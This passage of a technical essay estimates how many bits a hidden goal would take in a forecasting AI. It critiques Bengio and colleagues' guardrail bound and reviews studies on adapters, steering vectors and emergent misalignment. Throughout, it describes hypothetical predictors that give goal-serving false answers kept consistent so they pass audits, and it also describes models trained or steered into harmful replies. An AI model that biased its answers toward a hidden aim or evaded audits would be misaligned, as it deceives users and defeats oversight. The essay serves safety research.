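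He also tries to compare the extra computation with the parameters saved by a simpler goal. If a network can take 10,000 steps in sequence and needs ten of them to decide to behave well for strategic reasons, it uses 0.1% of its computation on the decision. By his generous estimate, a simpler goal saves at most 0.0001% of its parameters. He therefore guesses that the extra computation matters more, but he calls the calculation hazy and notes that both amounts could be too small to affect training.

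The same distinction explains how a story can take only 70 bits even though deception seems laborious. The program stores one premise, and the world model supplies the details, much as it does for honest answers. With a fixed premise, the extra computation may also be small, since each question still takes one estimate, or two in the weighted version. Searching for a premise that would pass likely audits could take far more computation. A network that can't finish the search in the steps available would have to store some of the results, which would increase the description length.

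The running total uses the 70-bit version, which is enough for small shifts on a topic with few checked links. The weighted story would add 47 bits to the total, and a story that also covers questions about the posterior would add roughly 70 more.

| Item | Bits |
|---|---|
| Name the goal | 120 |
| Search for the answer that serves it and report that answer | 160 |
| Recognise the questions worth a false answer | 150 |
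| Keep the false answers consistent | 70 |
| Total | 500 |

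## Counting behaviours instead of programs

The 500-bit total is the length of a program. One can instead count behaviours by asking what share of all possible predictors would give answers that serve a hidden goal. If the share is one in 2^n, it takes n bits to pick out such a predictor. Bengio and colleagues count this way and get much larger numbers.

### One good move in a hundred

In his talk, Bengio illustrates the count with Go. He supposes that about one move in a hundred is good at each turn, and that a player must make about a hundred good moves to beat a reasonable opponent. A player who moves at random then wins with a probability of 0.01^100, or 10^-200. The negative base-2 logarithm of this probability is 664 bits.

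Bengio reads the 664 bits as the length of the description needed to specify a winning policy, meaning a rule for choosing moves. He also uses the number as a score for agency. The laws of physics would score zero, and a system that reliably achieves its goals against determined opponents would score very high. He argues that agentic predictors occupy a share of the space of all predictors that shrinks exponentially as the score rises. A predictor that biased its forecasts to get more computing power would then be so rare that training would be very unlikely to find one by chance.

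Bengio and colleagues give a larger example in their paper. The predictor serves as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and the harm is severe damage to the mental health of many users who were healthy at the start. One bad reply wouldn't do this. The chatbot would have to make each user more vulnerable over a long period, and the guardrail would have to judge each of the critical replies safe. With 100 critical replies to each of 100 users, that takes 10,000 errors in the same direction. If 1% of comparable predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all of them is

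0.01^10,000 = 10^-20,000

This is about 66,400 bits, or 133 times the length of the patch. The paper offers the 1% only as an illustration and says that its theorem doesn't assume independence.

### The theorem

The theorem concerns predictors that are dangerous in a specific sense. The designers choose a harm and a limit. A predictor is dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of that harm by more than the limit, compared with a system that never answers. The theorem then says that at every step of training,

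chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

If all randomly initialised networks are sorted into loss bands before training, R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band. C_bad is the largest factor by which training raises that share within any band. If R_shell is one in a trillion and C_bad is 1,000, training produces a dangerous predictor with probability at most one in a billion.

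After training, the dangerous share of each band is at most C_bad times what it was at initialisation, so it is at most C_bad × R_shell. The overall chance is an average of these shares, weighted by how often training ends up in each band, so it is also at most C_bad × R_shell.

So the theorem still holds, and the dispute is about the size of the two factors. Formally, C_bad only has to be finite, so it could be 10^20,000. Bengio and colleagues give a structural argument that R_shell is small, but acknowledge that they haven't formally established this for any specific scenario.

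### Four exponents

An appendix to the paper breaks the bound into parts. For each loss band B, the dangerous share after t steps of training is at most

exp[ K_B(t) + K_B^μ + log N_H(B) − d_B Ψ_B ]

The last term makes the bound small, and the other three can make it larger.

- d_B Ψ_B is the sparsity of a harmful pattern of errors, measured as if every direction of error in the band were equally common. The number d_B is roughly the number of questions that the predictor can answer.
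- log N_H(B) allows for there being many harmful patterns. Any of them will do, so their shares add up.
- K_B^μ is the initialisation distortion, which measures how much more common harmful patterns are among randomly initialised networks than the even measure implies.
- K_B(t) measures how far training can single out dangerous predictors by features it responds to, such as gradients and the curvature of the loss.

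Bengio and colleagues work out the first term for a simple case in which errors are isotropic, or equally likely in all directions. A predictor's errors are then a random point on a sphere with d dimensions, of which m matter for the harm. On average, the harm-relevant dimensions contain a fraction b = m/d of the squared error. If danger requires a larger fraction v, its probability is at most

exp[ −(d/2) × ( v ln(v/b) + (1 − v) ln((1 − v)/(1 − b)) ) ]

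With a million dimensions, 10,000 of them harm-relevant, and a threshold of 0.1, b is 0.01 and the expression in the inner brackets is 0.2303 − 0.0858 = 0.1445. Multiplying by 500,000 gives an exponent of about 72,000 nats. A nat is the unit for natural logarithms and equals 1.44 bits, so this is about 104,000 bits.

According to the paper, log N_H(B) and K_B(t) should grow with the 10,000 harm-relevant dimensions and not with the million. Even so, 72,000 nats is only 7.2 nats per harm-relevant dimension, and the bound would be useless if the other three terms together came to that much.

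The result is also sensitive to the threshold. At a threshold of 0.02, which is still twice the average, the exponent falls to about 2,000 nats.

### Flat directions

In the isotropic case, the loss rises equally fast in every direction. Bengio and colleagues warn that the sparsity exponent can collapse if harm-relevant errors lie along flat directions, where a predictor can be badly wrong with little increase in loss.

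It doesn't take much flatness to reach the threshold. Suppose the loss rises 11 times more slowly along the 10,000 harm-relevant directions than along the other 990,000. A typical predictor in the band then has 11 times as much squared error in each harm-relevant direction as in each of the others. The harm-relevant share of the squared error becomes 110,000 out of 1,100,000, or 10%, which is the threshold, so the exponent is zero.

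The loss could easily be that flat for questions about rare harms. On the log-odds scale the guardrail uses, expected log loss rises about 25 times more slowly around an honest answer of 1% than around one of 50%. Reporting a 1% risk as 0.5% raises the expected loss by only 0.0028 bits. The paper's requirement that training give enough weight to questions about harm counteracts this, since asking those questions 25 times as often would make their loss as steep as it is around 50%. The argument therefore depends heavily on the weight given to safety questions, and "non-negligible" may be too weak a requirement.

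### The same play from a short program

The larger problem is that a short program can produce a rare behaviour. If a system's world model can already estimate who will win a game of Go, a program can go through the legal moves, estimate the chance of winning after each, and play the best one. Using the illustrative bit counts, naming the goal and calling the estimate takes 70 bits and the search takes six calls, or 120 bits, for a total of 190 bits instead of 664.

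The program also stays the same length however many games it plays. Counting behaviours gives 66,400 bits for winning a hundred games in a row, while the program that does this is still 190 bits long.

| Behaviour | Bits by share of behaviours | Bits as a program |
|---|---|---|
| Winning one game of Go | 664 | 190 |
| Winning 100 games of Go | 66,400 | 190 |
| 100 false answers that serve a goal | 664 | 500 |
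| 10,000 false answers that serve a goal | 66,400 | 500 |

The last two rows use the same 1% chance per answer and assume that the 500-bit patch covers all the answers. Under these assumptions, the patch takes fewer bits than counting behaviours does for any set of more than 75 answers.

The two counts are consistent. If random policies are numbered like the random tests for a recogniser, the first winning policy is expected after about 10^200 of them, so its number takes about 664 bits. Some winning policy therefore has a description of roughly that length, but another may have a much shorter one. The 664 bits are thus an upper limit on the length of the shortest description, whereas the argument needs a lower limit.

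Bengio's number still makes sense as a score for agency. A strong player steers the game towards an unlikely result, so it deserves a high score even if the program choosing its moves is short. But a high score doesn't imply that strong players are rare among the systems that training might produce.

The chatbot example has the same weakness, because the 10,000 errors could share a cause. Suppose that 1% of the predictors in a band contain a rule that makes them underestimate this harm, and the other 99% never underestimate it. Each error then occurs in 1% of predictors, as in the example, but so does the complete set of 10,000. If we know only that each error occurs in 1% of predictors, the complete set could occur in anywhere from zero to 1% of them. The figure of 10^-20,000 comes entirely from the assumption that the errors are independent, which the paper disclaims.

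Bengio and colleagues consider whether the errors could share a cause. They argue that it makes no difference whether the errors come from an optimiser inside the network or from ordinary approximation error, because the harm requires the same structured pattern of errors either way, and that pattern is geometrically sparse. This is correct if every pattern counts equally. But R_shell is a share of randomly initialised networks, and some patterns may come up far more often than others in those networks, so the cause matters.

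### A count with the opposite conclusion

Counting arguments of this kind have a poor record. The post *counting arguments in ai safety* gives their general form: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. The best-known example in AI safety reaches the opposite conclusion from Bengio's. It holds that a schemer, such as evhub's Pascal-like system, can have almost any goal, while a well-behaved system can have only a few, so there are more possible schemers and we should expect training to find one.

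*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* objects that the same reasoning wrongly predicts that large networks will only memorise their training data. Nearly all the functions that fit a set of training images give nonsense on new images, so if training picked evenly among those functions, it would almost always produce a network that fails on new images. In practice, networks usually do well on them.

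In a comment, evhub agreed that counting functions is never sound, and said that the counting arguments he favours are about parameter settings. Many parameter settings can make a network compute the same function, so a function can be common among networks even if it is one of a vast number. The objection also applies to the reassuring count, because an even count of functions can't show that schemers are unlikely if it can't show that they are likely.

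### What random networks compute

Suppose a network has 1,000 weights, each +1 or −1. If a function depends on only 100 of them, the other 900 can take any values, so at least 2^900 of the 2^1,000 settings compute that function. A function that depends on 200 weights might have only 2^800 settings, which would make it 2^100 times rarer. Functions that depend on few weights therefore turn up much more often when the weights are chosen at random.

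Guillermo Valle-Pérez and two co-authors made this argument for deep networks in 2019. As summarised in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026), the probability that random weights produce a given function varies by orders of magnitude and falls roughly exponentially as the function's description gets longer. Carlsmith mentions that Chris Mingard connected such findings with the Levin bound, a theoretical result that predicts a preference for simple functions. According to *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025), networks have this preference even before training.

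In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) tested how the preference for simple functions affects learning. They trained networks to compute functions of yes-or-no inputs, and changed the strength of the preference by moving the networks between an ordered and a chaotic regime. Using the preference at initialisation and the fit to the data, they accurately predicted what the trained networks had learned. They also found that the preference exactly counteracts the growth in the number of functions as complexity increases. Roughly, each extra bit of description doubles the number of functions and halves the share of each.

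This cancellation is a problem for the count of behaviours, which includes the growth in numbers but not the fall in shares. Developers also couldn't easily make the count valid by removing the preference. Pakman and colleagues report that moving networks towards the chaotic regime weakened the preference, and that the networks then did worse on new data.

Pakman and colleagues estimated how many settings of a small network's weights classify every training image of handwritten digits correctly, and how accurately those settings classify 10,000 new images. With 600 training images, the typical setting for their basic network got 75% of the new images right. If all labellings of the new images were equally likely, a network would get 10% right on average, and the probability of getting 75% right would be about 2^-17,000. Counting behaviours therefore gives this result a description length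 of about 17,000 bits, even though most of the weight settings that fit the training images achieve roughly 75%.

Several of these studies use substitutes for description length, which leaves a gap in the evidence. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) mentions Lempel–Ziv measures, which come from file compression and detect repetition. A million digits of pi contain no useful repetition, so a file compressor shrinks them no better than random digits, even though a short program can compute them. Winning Go moves and false answers that a planner works out one at a time are more like the digits of pi than like a repeated pattern.

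The experiments therefore show that random networks are biased towards regular functions, but not that they are biased towards every function with a short program. A program that does a lot of computation for its length might be much rarer among random networks than its length implies. The true figure for the deviating predictor may lie between the two counts, but nobody has published a measurement, and my guess would be arbitrary.

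### Whether training follows the shares

Gradient descent doesn't draw networks at random, so a function's share of random networks might be a poor guide to what training finds. In 2022, Chiang and others proposed the volume hypothesis, that networks do well on new data mainly because, by volume, most weight settings that fit the training data do. On this view, almost any method of finding a good fit would work.

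Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis from weaker ones. In the strong version, training samples from the Bayesian posterior over weights, so a network's chance of being learned depends only on its loss and its share at initialisation. They think this is probably false for real networks, partly because gradient descent settles much faster along steep directions than along flat ones. They find it more plausible that the shares determine which low-loss region training ends up in.

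Experiments had disagreed. Peleg and Hein (2024) drew random weights until a network fitted its training data, and the results were worse than those of gradient descent. Yang and others (2026) estimated the shares by a method from physics and found that typical networks with low training loss often did as well as trained ones. Pakman and colleagues noticed that the first experiment used at most 32 training examples and the second used many more, so they tried sizes in between. These are the results for their basic network on handwritten digits:

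| Training images | Typical random network that fits them | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% |

Across three networks and two sets of images, gradient descent led by 21 to 30 percentage points with 30 training images and by 5 to 14 points with 600. The lead shrank in most cases, though for one network it grew again between 300 and 600 images.

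Theory doesn't settle the question either. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that the volume hypothesis fails for matrix factorisation, a simple stand-in for a neural network, when the network is wide compared with its depth. In that case, gradient descent is necessary for good results on new data. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* treats it as an open question whether any preference that comes from initialisation remains visible after training.

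A behaviour's share at initialisation therefore seems to matter, and gradient descent adds a further bias. In experiments by Pakman and colleagues, this bias favoured correct answers, which is mildly encouraging for a plain predictor. But their new images came from the same source as the training images, whereas a hidden goal would act on questions that have no comparable examples in the training data.

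### The size of the distortion

The bound accounts for a preference for short programs in K_B^μ, the initialisation distortion. Suppose each extra bit of program halves a predictor's share. The patch, at about 500 bits, would then give the deviating predictor a share of about 2^-500, which has a negative logarithm of 347 nats. The even measure gives 72,240 nats in the isotropic example, so the distortion would be about 71,900 nats and would cancel more than 99% of the sparsity term.

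Bengio and colleagues set this term to zero in their idealised case, and suggest that a cautious initialisation could even make it helpful. If an untrained network starts with all its answers near 50%, it is unlikely to give a harm a probability low enough for the guardrail to let a dangerous answer through. This is true of untrained networks in general, but the bound compares networks within a loss band. In a band with low loss, nearly all networks give low probabilities to most harms because the honest probabilities are low, so starting near 50% offers little protection.

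Their main reply is that training never rewards an answer for its consequences, so no training signal points towards the dangerous set. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not a guarantee.

The reply is a good reason to expect a small C_bad, though training could still favour dangerous predictors by accident if they shared some feature that it responds to. However, the reply doesn't help with R_shell. Simple rules leave most of the weights free, so they are common among random networks even before training has rewarded anything.

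Low loss doesn't exclude the deviating predictor either. A hundred five-point shifts, at 0.0078 bits each, raise the average loss over a billion equally weighted questions by about 8 × 10^-10 bits, so any realistic loss band would contain both the plain and the deviating predictor. Only the honest posterior has exactly zero loss. The paper offers this as a fallback for readers who doubt the claim about C_bad, but it applies only in the limit of unlimited computation.

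### Sampling within a loss band

Bengio and colleagues propose a way to test their claim. Researchers would initialise many networks, train many others, and record the losses of both groups. They would then search for dangerous predictors within narrow loss bands, especially those where training tends to end up. If they found many, R_shell couldn't be small. Bengio and colleagues say the test can refute the claim but can't confirm it, since a failed search may have looked in the wrong places.

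Plain random sampling would confirm very little. If researchers drew a billion networks from a band and found no dangerous one, they could be 95% confident that the dangerous share was below three in a billion. That bound is about 28 bits, far short of both 500 and 66,400. Drawing the networks would also be impossible in practice. Scherlis and Belrose estimate that random initialisation has a one in 10^360,000,000 chance of producing a network that behaves almost exactly like Pythia 31M, a small language model. Even an ordinary trained network is extremely rare by this measure, so only comparisons within a band are meaningful.

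The paper suggests borrowing methods from physics that estimate very small shares without sampling them directly. Pakman and colleagues used one of these, the Wang–Landau algorithm, and their experiment is a small working model of the proposed test. It works as follows:

1. Divide the possible networks into cells by training accuracy and test accuracy, and start with the same estimated size for every cell.
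2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights, and find the cell of the new network.
3. Accept the change with a probability equal to the old cell's estimated size divided by the new cell's, or always if the new cell seems smaller.
4. Raise the estimated size of whichever cell the walk is now in, so that the walk becomes less likely to return there.
5. When the walk has visited all the cells about equally often, make the increases smaller and continue.

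The walk spends as much time in tiny cells as in huge ones, so it can compare cells whose sizes differ by many orders of magnitude. Pakman and colleagues looked only at networks that misclassified at most five training images, which is close to sampling within a loss band.

For the present dispute, one would replace test accuracy with a measure of how many answers serve the goal. A small forecaster could have 100 designated questions in a fixed order, and the walk would estimate what share of networks in the band shift the answer to the first question in a chosen direction, then the answers to the first two, and so on. If the shifts are independent and each occurs in 1% of networks, every further question adds 6.6 bits. If one rule can produce them all, the total should rise at first and then level off at the number of bits the rule takes in a real network.

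The main obstacle is computing time. The networks in the experiment had at most 151,862 weights, each with only two possible values. With 300 or 600 training images, the runs took between 274 and 645 hours on machines with four to six graphics processors, because every step requires retesting the network on all the images. For larger networks, Bengio and colleagues mention stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a form of gradient descent with added noise that eventually samples from the Bayesian posterior. Scherlis and Belrose say it might also be used to check their own volume estimates, but they note that it samples correctly only after unrealistically long runs.

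## Measuring the added bits in trained networks

Nobody has measured the length of a hidden goal in a real network, but an experiment can put an upper limit on it. Researchers can look for the smallest change that makes a capable model pursue something new, then count the bits needed to write that change down. The shortest possible change can't be longer than one that works. Published experiments of this kind have mostly measured skills, styles and bad behaviour rather than goals, and they have used language models rather than plain predictors, but their results can still be compared with the estimate of 500 bits.

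### A working program as an upper limit

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measure something very close to a conditional description length. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, they define C(T_δ | θ) as the length of the shortest program that reaches the score when it can read the weights. The programs are in Python, and neither the weights nor the standard libraries count toward the length.

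The search for short programs covers three types. A program can contain a compressed prompt, compressed examples for training the model before it is used, or an adapter (a small set of extra parameters attached to a frozen model). The model itself compresses the prompt or examples, so text to which it assigns high probability takes few bits.

On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the unmodified models scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. A 4,358-bit program raised Olmo3-32B's score to 72.2%. A 3,992-bit program raised a smaller model's English-to-French translation score from 22.6 to 34.4 on a scale that measures overlap with human translations.

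Reaching 78.4% on the maths problems took about 1.2 million bits, about 275 times as many as reaching a score six percentage points lower. Similarly, a hidden goal might take few bits to add if the model can make errors in pursuing it, but many if the model must almost never falsify a checked answer.

The number of added bits also depends on what the model has already learned. Before it was trained on instructions and tasks, Olmo3-7B needed about five million bits to reach its best maths score. After that training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits hardly improved the score. Vergara-Browne and colleagues note that the training included practice problems for this test, which could explain part of the drop in bits.

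All these figures are upper limits, and they leave out the work of finding the program. Researchers might train thousands of candidates and report only the length of the best one.

### Charging for each example

Prequential coding is a way to count the bits that a model gets from its training examples. Suppose a sender and a receiver have identical copies of a model and have agreed on a training procedure. Both have the questions, but only the sender has the answers. The sender encodes the first answer using the model's current prediction, and both then train their copies on it. The sender encodes the second answer using the updated prediction, and so on. The length of the whole message is

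MDL = Σ −log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θᵢ₋₁)

Here xᵢ is a question, yᵢ is its answer, and θᵢ₋₁ is the model's parameters after the first i − 1 examples. The code length of each answer is the model's log loss on it just before training on it. Once the receiver has every answer, they can repeat the training, including any further passes through the data, and reproduce the trained model exactly. The length of the message is therefore an upper limit on the description length of the change, given the original model, the questions and the training procedure.

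Some of the message may say nothing about new questions. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, subtract that part. With n examples and a final model whose average loss on new questions is L_test, the excess description length is

EDL = MDL − n × L_test

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 50%, 80%, 95% and 99% to the desired answers to four successive questions. Encoding these answers takes 1 + 0.322 + 0.074 + 0.0145 = 1.41 bits. If the final model assigns 99% to the desired answers on new questions, encoding four of them would take 0.06 bits, so the excess is 1.35 bits. A model that stayed at 50% for 1,000 examples and then jumped to 99% would have an excess of about 986 bits. If the answers were coin tosses, a well-calibrated model would need one bit for each answer both before and after training, so the excess would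 be zero.

Donoway and colleagues prove that the excess is never negative on average, provided that no training step is expected to make the model worse on new questions. Training for too long can break this condition. They also show that the excess per example, EDL/n, is the average expected loss during training minus the expected final loss. If the model approaches its lowest possible loss, EDL/n approaches the per-example value of surplus description length, an older measure that subtracts the lowest possible loss instead of the achieved one. The older measure is hard to compute because nobody knows the lowest possible loss of a large network. The excess depends on the training procedure, so comparisons between two behaviours must use the same procedure for both.

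The receiver needs the whole message to rebuild the model, including the part that the subtraction removes, so the excess is not an upper limit on the length of the patch. When the answers are noisy, the message can be many times longer than the excess.

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, on average, about which rule is correct, though a single answer can carry more. If 1,024 rules are equally likely and only one predicts a "yes", then a "yes" has a probability of 1/1,024 and carries ten bits, but such answers are rare. The paper mistakenly suggests that the average can exceed the uncertainty in the answer. If all 2^50 possible goals start out equally likely, conveying a goal's 50-bit name therefore takes at least 50 yes-or-no examples on average.

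### Eliciting and teaching

The measure's main use is to distinguish eliciting an ability that a model already has from teaching it a new one. When training elicits an ability, each example adds fewer bits than the one before, and the total is small. When training teaches a new ability, the excess bits per example can rise at first, because the model has to learn several parts before any of them helps much.

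The two cases also need different numbers of parameters. Donoway and colleagues report that small adapters fall behind full training at roughly 0.01 to 0.1 bits of excess per trainable parameter when the model already has the ability, and only at more than one bit per parameter when the ability is new. In one test, after they taught models a skill such as multiplication in a different notation, the original task behaved like elicitation, and the information needed fell by a factor of 10 to 100. *Bits That Count* reports that a few bits in a single example are often enough to unlock a large share of a model's best performance, if the model already had the ability.

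This is close to the question about the patch. Pointing at "computing power" in a model that already has the concept should look like elicitation, while building an estimate of how investors and auditors respond to forecasts should look like teaching. In principle, researchers could use training curves to tell which items the world model already supplies, without having to find them inside the network.

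### From parameters to bits

Many of the relevant experiments report a number of trained parameters rather than a number of bits. Most use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes each original weight matrix W and replaces it with

W + (a/r) × B × A

Here a is a fixed scale, r is a small number called the rank, and training changes only A and B. For a matrix with d_in inputs and d_out outputs, the adapter has r × (d_in + d_out) parameters. With a rank of 1, B is a single column and A a single row, so the adapter detects one direction in the input and adds one direction to the output.

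In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) measured how much information an adapter can hold by training adapters to memorise sequences of 64 random tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each sequence contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits, and knowledge of language does not help to predict it. If the adapted model can encode a sequence in 300 bits, the adapter must hold 404 bits about it. The researchers added sequences until the total number of bits held by the adapter stopped rising.

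On a small language model with 2.2 million parameters, the adapters held 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trainable parameter, compared with 3.95 for training the whole model. Rank-1 adapters on two larger Qwen2.5 models held between 2.0 and 2.5, and the readings were still rising slowly when training stopped. Capacity also depended on where the adapter was placed: with about 37,000 parameters, an adapter on the attention layers held 2.03 bits per parameter, while one on the other main layers held 3.06.

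Suppose a rank-1 adapter modifies one matrix with 5,000 inputs and 5,000 outputs. It has 10,000 parameters, which can hold about 20,000 bits at 2 bits each. If this adapter gave a model a new goal, the goal and everything needed to act on it would take at most about 20,000 bits, which is 40 times the estimate for the whole patch. The 2 bits per parameter is a measured capacity, not a proven limit. The only certain upper bound is the size of the saved adapter, which is 160,000 bits at 16 bits per parameter. By the thresholds for elicitation, however, the same adapter would fall behind full training after absorbing only 100 to 1,000 bits of useful information.

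Pretraining doesn't seem to increase how much information adapters can store. When Tan and colleagues attached adapters to a network with random weights and let training adjust the scale of its output, the adapters stored slightly more than they did on a pretrained network. A rich world model therefore lets a small adapter do more by giving it concepts to refer to, not by increasing its capacity.

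The apparent complexity of a normal training update is also a poor guide to how much information it contains. *Rank measures* count how many independent directions an update uses. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) reports that, by one such measure, an update used 97% of the available directions, but the difference between two random initialisations, which is pure noise, used 99.6%. Taking the 97% figure at face value would greatly overestimate the change.

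A written instruction can be shorter than any of these adapters. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021), which estimates the description lengths of machine-learning models, puts English at about one bit per character or ten bits per word. An instruction of 20 tokens has roughly 80 characters or 15 words, so it takes 80 to 150 bits, perhaps 100. At the same rates, the phrase "computing power for this system" takes 31 to 50 bits, while a code with five bits per character needs 155.

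However, such an instruction works only in a model trained to follow instructions. A plain predictor given the text "get more computing power" uses it as evidence about the writer, which may shift its forecasts slightly, but it has no routine for adopting the aim. The 160 bits for action include that routine, as do the tens of thousands of bits needed if the pieces are missing.

### Changing a handful of parameters

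The smallest successful adapter so far, from *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026), has 13 parameters. The method calculates the strongest directions in each weight matrix from the model itself, generates fixed random matrices, and trains only the few numbers that determine how to mix them. All the layers can share the same numbers. The 13 numbers take 26 bytes, or 208 bits. The full description also includes a short seed for the random matrices and the code that applies them.

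Training these 208 bits with reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K from 76% to 91%, and training 120 parameters raised it to 95%. Training on written solutions instead raised it to only 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120. Morris and colleagues suggest that learning from a written solution makes the model fit a lot of irrelevant detail, whereas a reward carries at most one bit, all of it about whether the model succeeded.

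Part of the jump from 76% may come from learning how to present an answer, since the untrained model already scored 88.2% on these problems in a different test set-up from the same paper. But training the same number of parameters also raised the average over six maths tests from 40.3% to 50.1%, and formatting can hardly explain all of that gain. Training all 7.6 billion parameters gave 55.2%. Morris and colleagues add that Qwen models may already have been trained on similar problems.

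*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully trained one. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters take 1,600 bits. Closing 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters.

Geometry helps to explain why random choices work. In ordinary three-dimensional space, almost any straight line through a given point will hit a large flat wall elsewhere. Almost every line will miss a thin wire, but almost any plane through the point will cut it. The search space needs as many dimensions as the target constrains, which is one for the wall and two for the wire.

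In *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks*, Cheng, Eslamian and colleagues (2026) train only a few numbers, which a fixed random map turns into an update of all the network's parameters. Training fails when the number of trained dimensions is below some threshold and succeeds when it is slightly above. Earlier work had found this threshold and explained it geometrically. Cheng and colleagues predict it from how steeply the loss rises in each direction and how far the solution lies along each one, though in full training runs the threshold also depends on the training set-up.

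For a hidden goal, the threshold would show how many independent constraints the new behaviour puts on the weights. The number of bits also depends on how precisely each dimension must be specified. Twenty numbers take 320 bits at 16 bits each, but only 40 if two bits each are enough.

Changing a model's style can also take few parameters. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) added one new word to a model's vocabulary and trained only the 4,096 numbers that represent it. The word could make the model write for children, for example. Trained input vectors seem to hold much less per parameter than adapters. Tan and colleagues measured 0.19 bits per parameter for such vectors in their small model. At that rate the new word would hold about 780 bits, compared with about 8,200 at 2 bits per parameter.

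### Small changes that produce broad misbehaviour

The experiments closest to adding a hidden goal are on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad example makes it behave badly on unrelated topics. Jan Betley and co-authors reported this in 2025, after training models to write insecure code without warning the user. Edward Turner and co-authors then showed that a single rank-1 adapter could cause it.

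Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated the rank-1 experiment by training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice. They sampled 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions and had another model score them. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment but above 50 for coherence. The rate of misaligned answers rose sharply after training.

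At first, 40 examples of good advice seemed to correct the model's misalignment and protect it from further bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, bad advice could misalign the model again. Some of what an adapter learns in such experiments may therefore concern surface features of the text, such as length, and the bits used for those features shouldn't count toward the goal's description length.

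An adapter isn't necessary. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, gave the same 6,000 coding requests to a model before and after it was trained on insecure code. They averaged the difference in activations at each layer to get steering vectors, then added these to the original model's activations. In Qwen3.5-27B, they added the vectors at four of the 64 layers.

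The original Qwen3.5-27B complied with none of the harmful requests in two standard collections. With the steering vectors, it gave coherent harmful answers to 23.3% of the first collection and 35.3% of the second, slightly more than the model trained on insecure code. Across six models, the rate on the first collection ranged from 11.2% to 57.5%. Vectors from training on secure code had no comparable effect, so disturbing the model in an arbitrary direction isn't enough to produce the result.

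Most of the effect also lies in a few dimensions. As Cao and colleagues kept more dimensions of the vectors, the rate of harmful answers rose quickly up to about four dimensions and levelled off at ten. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) similarly finds 60–70% of the misalignment information in ten components.

The table compares these changes on one scale, counting 16 bits per stored number. The capacity figure of 2 bits per parameter comes from much larger adapters, so it may not hold for the smallest changes.

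| Change | Trained or stored numbers | Bits as a file | Bits at 2 per number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction of 20 tokens | none | about 100 | – |
| Smallest adapter for maths | 13 | 208 | – |
| Randomly chosen parameters | 100 | 1,600 | – |
| One new word | 4,096 | 65,536 | 8,192 |
| Rank-1 adapter on one matrix | 10,000 | 160,000 | 20,000 |
| Steering vectors at four layers, 5,000 numbers each | 20,000 | 320,000 | 40,000 |

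These experiments show that a small change can alter a model's behaviour on many topics at once, as a patch with a named goal would, but none of the changes clearly adds a goal. The steering tests count the harmful requests that the model answers, and a vector could raise that count just by making the model less likely to refuse. A model that gives reckless financial advice and also says cruel things may be playing an unpleasant character without planning towards anything.

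### Why the broad change is easier to learn

A hidden goal has to be selective, but in experiments, models trained on a narrow behavior, such as giving bad financial advice, often learn something broader.

Anna Soligo and three co-authors asked why in *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (2026), which Cao and colleagues cite. They could produce a model that gave bad advice in only one field, but they had to add a penalty for changing its answers elsewhere. Without the penalty, training settled on the broad change, which reached a lower loss and was more robust when they disturbed the model.

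Other experiments are consistent with this. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* tried 29 learning schedules on one model and one field, and none produced better behaviour outside that field at an equal or lower training loss. In synthetic tasks, *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that misalignment spread further from tasks the model had learned well. One would expect this if the tasks share a representation that the bad examples can change all at once.

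In a program, a restriction takes few bits. If "give bad advice" is a routine, "give bad advice about finance" needs one more name and one more call, or 70 bits by the illustrative bit counts. An adapter with room for 20,000 bits can easily hold those, so a lack of room probably doesn't explain the difficulty. Adding one direction to the activations changes everything that depends on that direction, whereas a restriction requires the network to detect the topic and cancel the change on all other topics. "Easier" in these experiments means a lower loss for a change of a given size, not a shorter program.

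The measured size of a broad change therefore leaves out the recogniser that a patch for a hidden goal needs, which may take many more bits in a network than the extra line takes in a program. The result is also mildly reassuring, because a bad aim acquired by accident would tend to affect a model's behaviour on many topics, where an audit could find it.

That reassurance is weaker for a forecaster. Soligo and co-authors had to add a penalty for changes outside one field, but log loss already penalises a forecaster for every false answer to a scored question. Training would remove a broad deviation and leave only a narrow one, if any, so the relevant description length is that of the narrow change.

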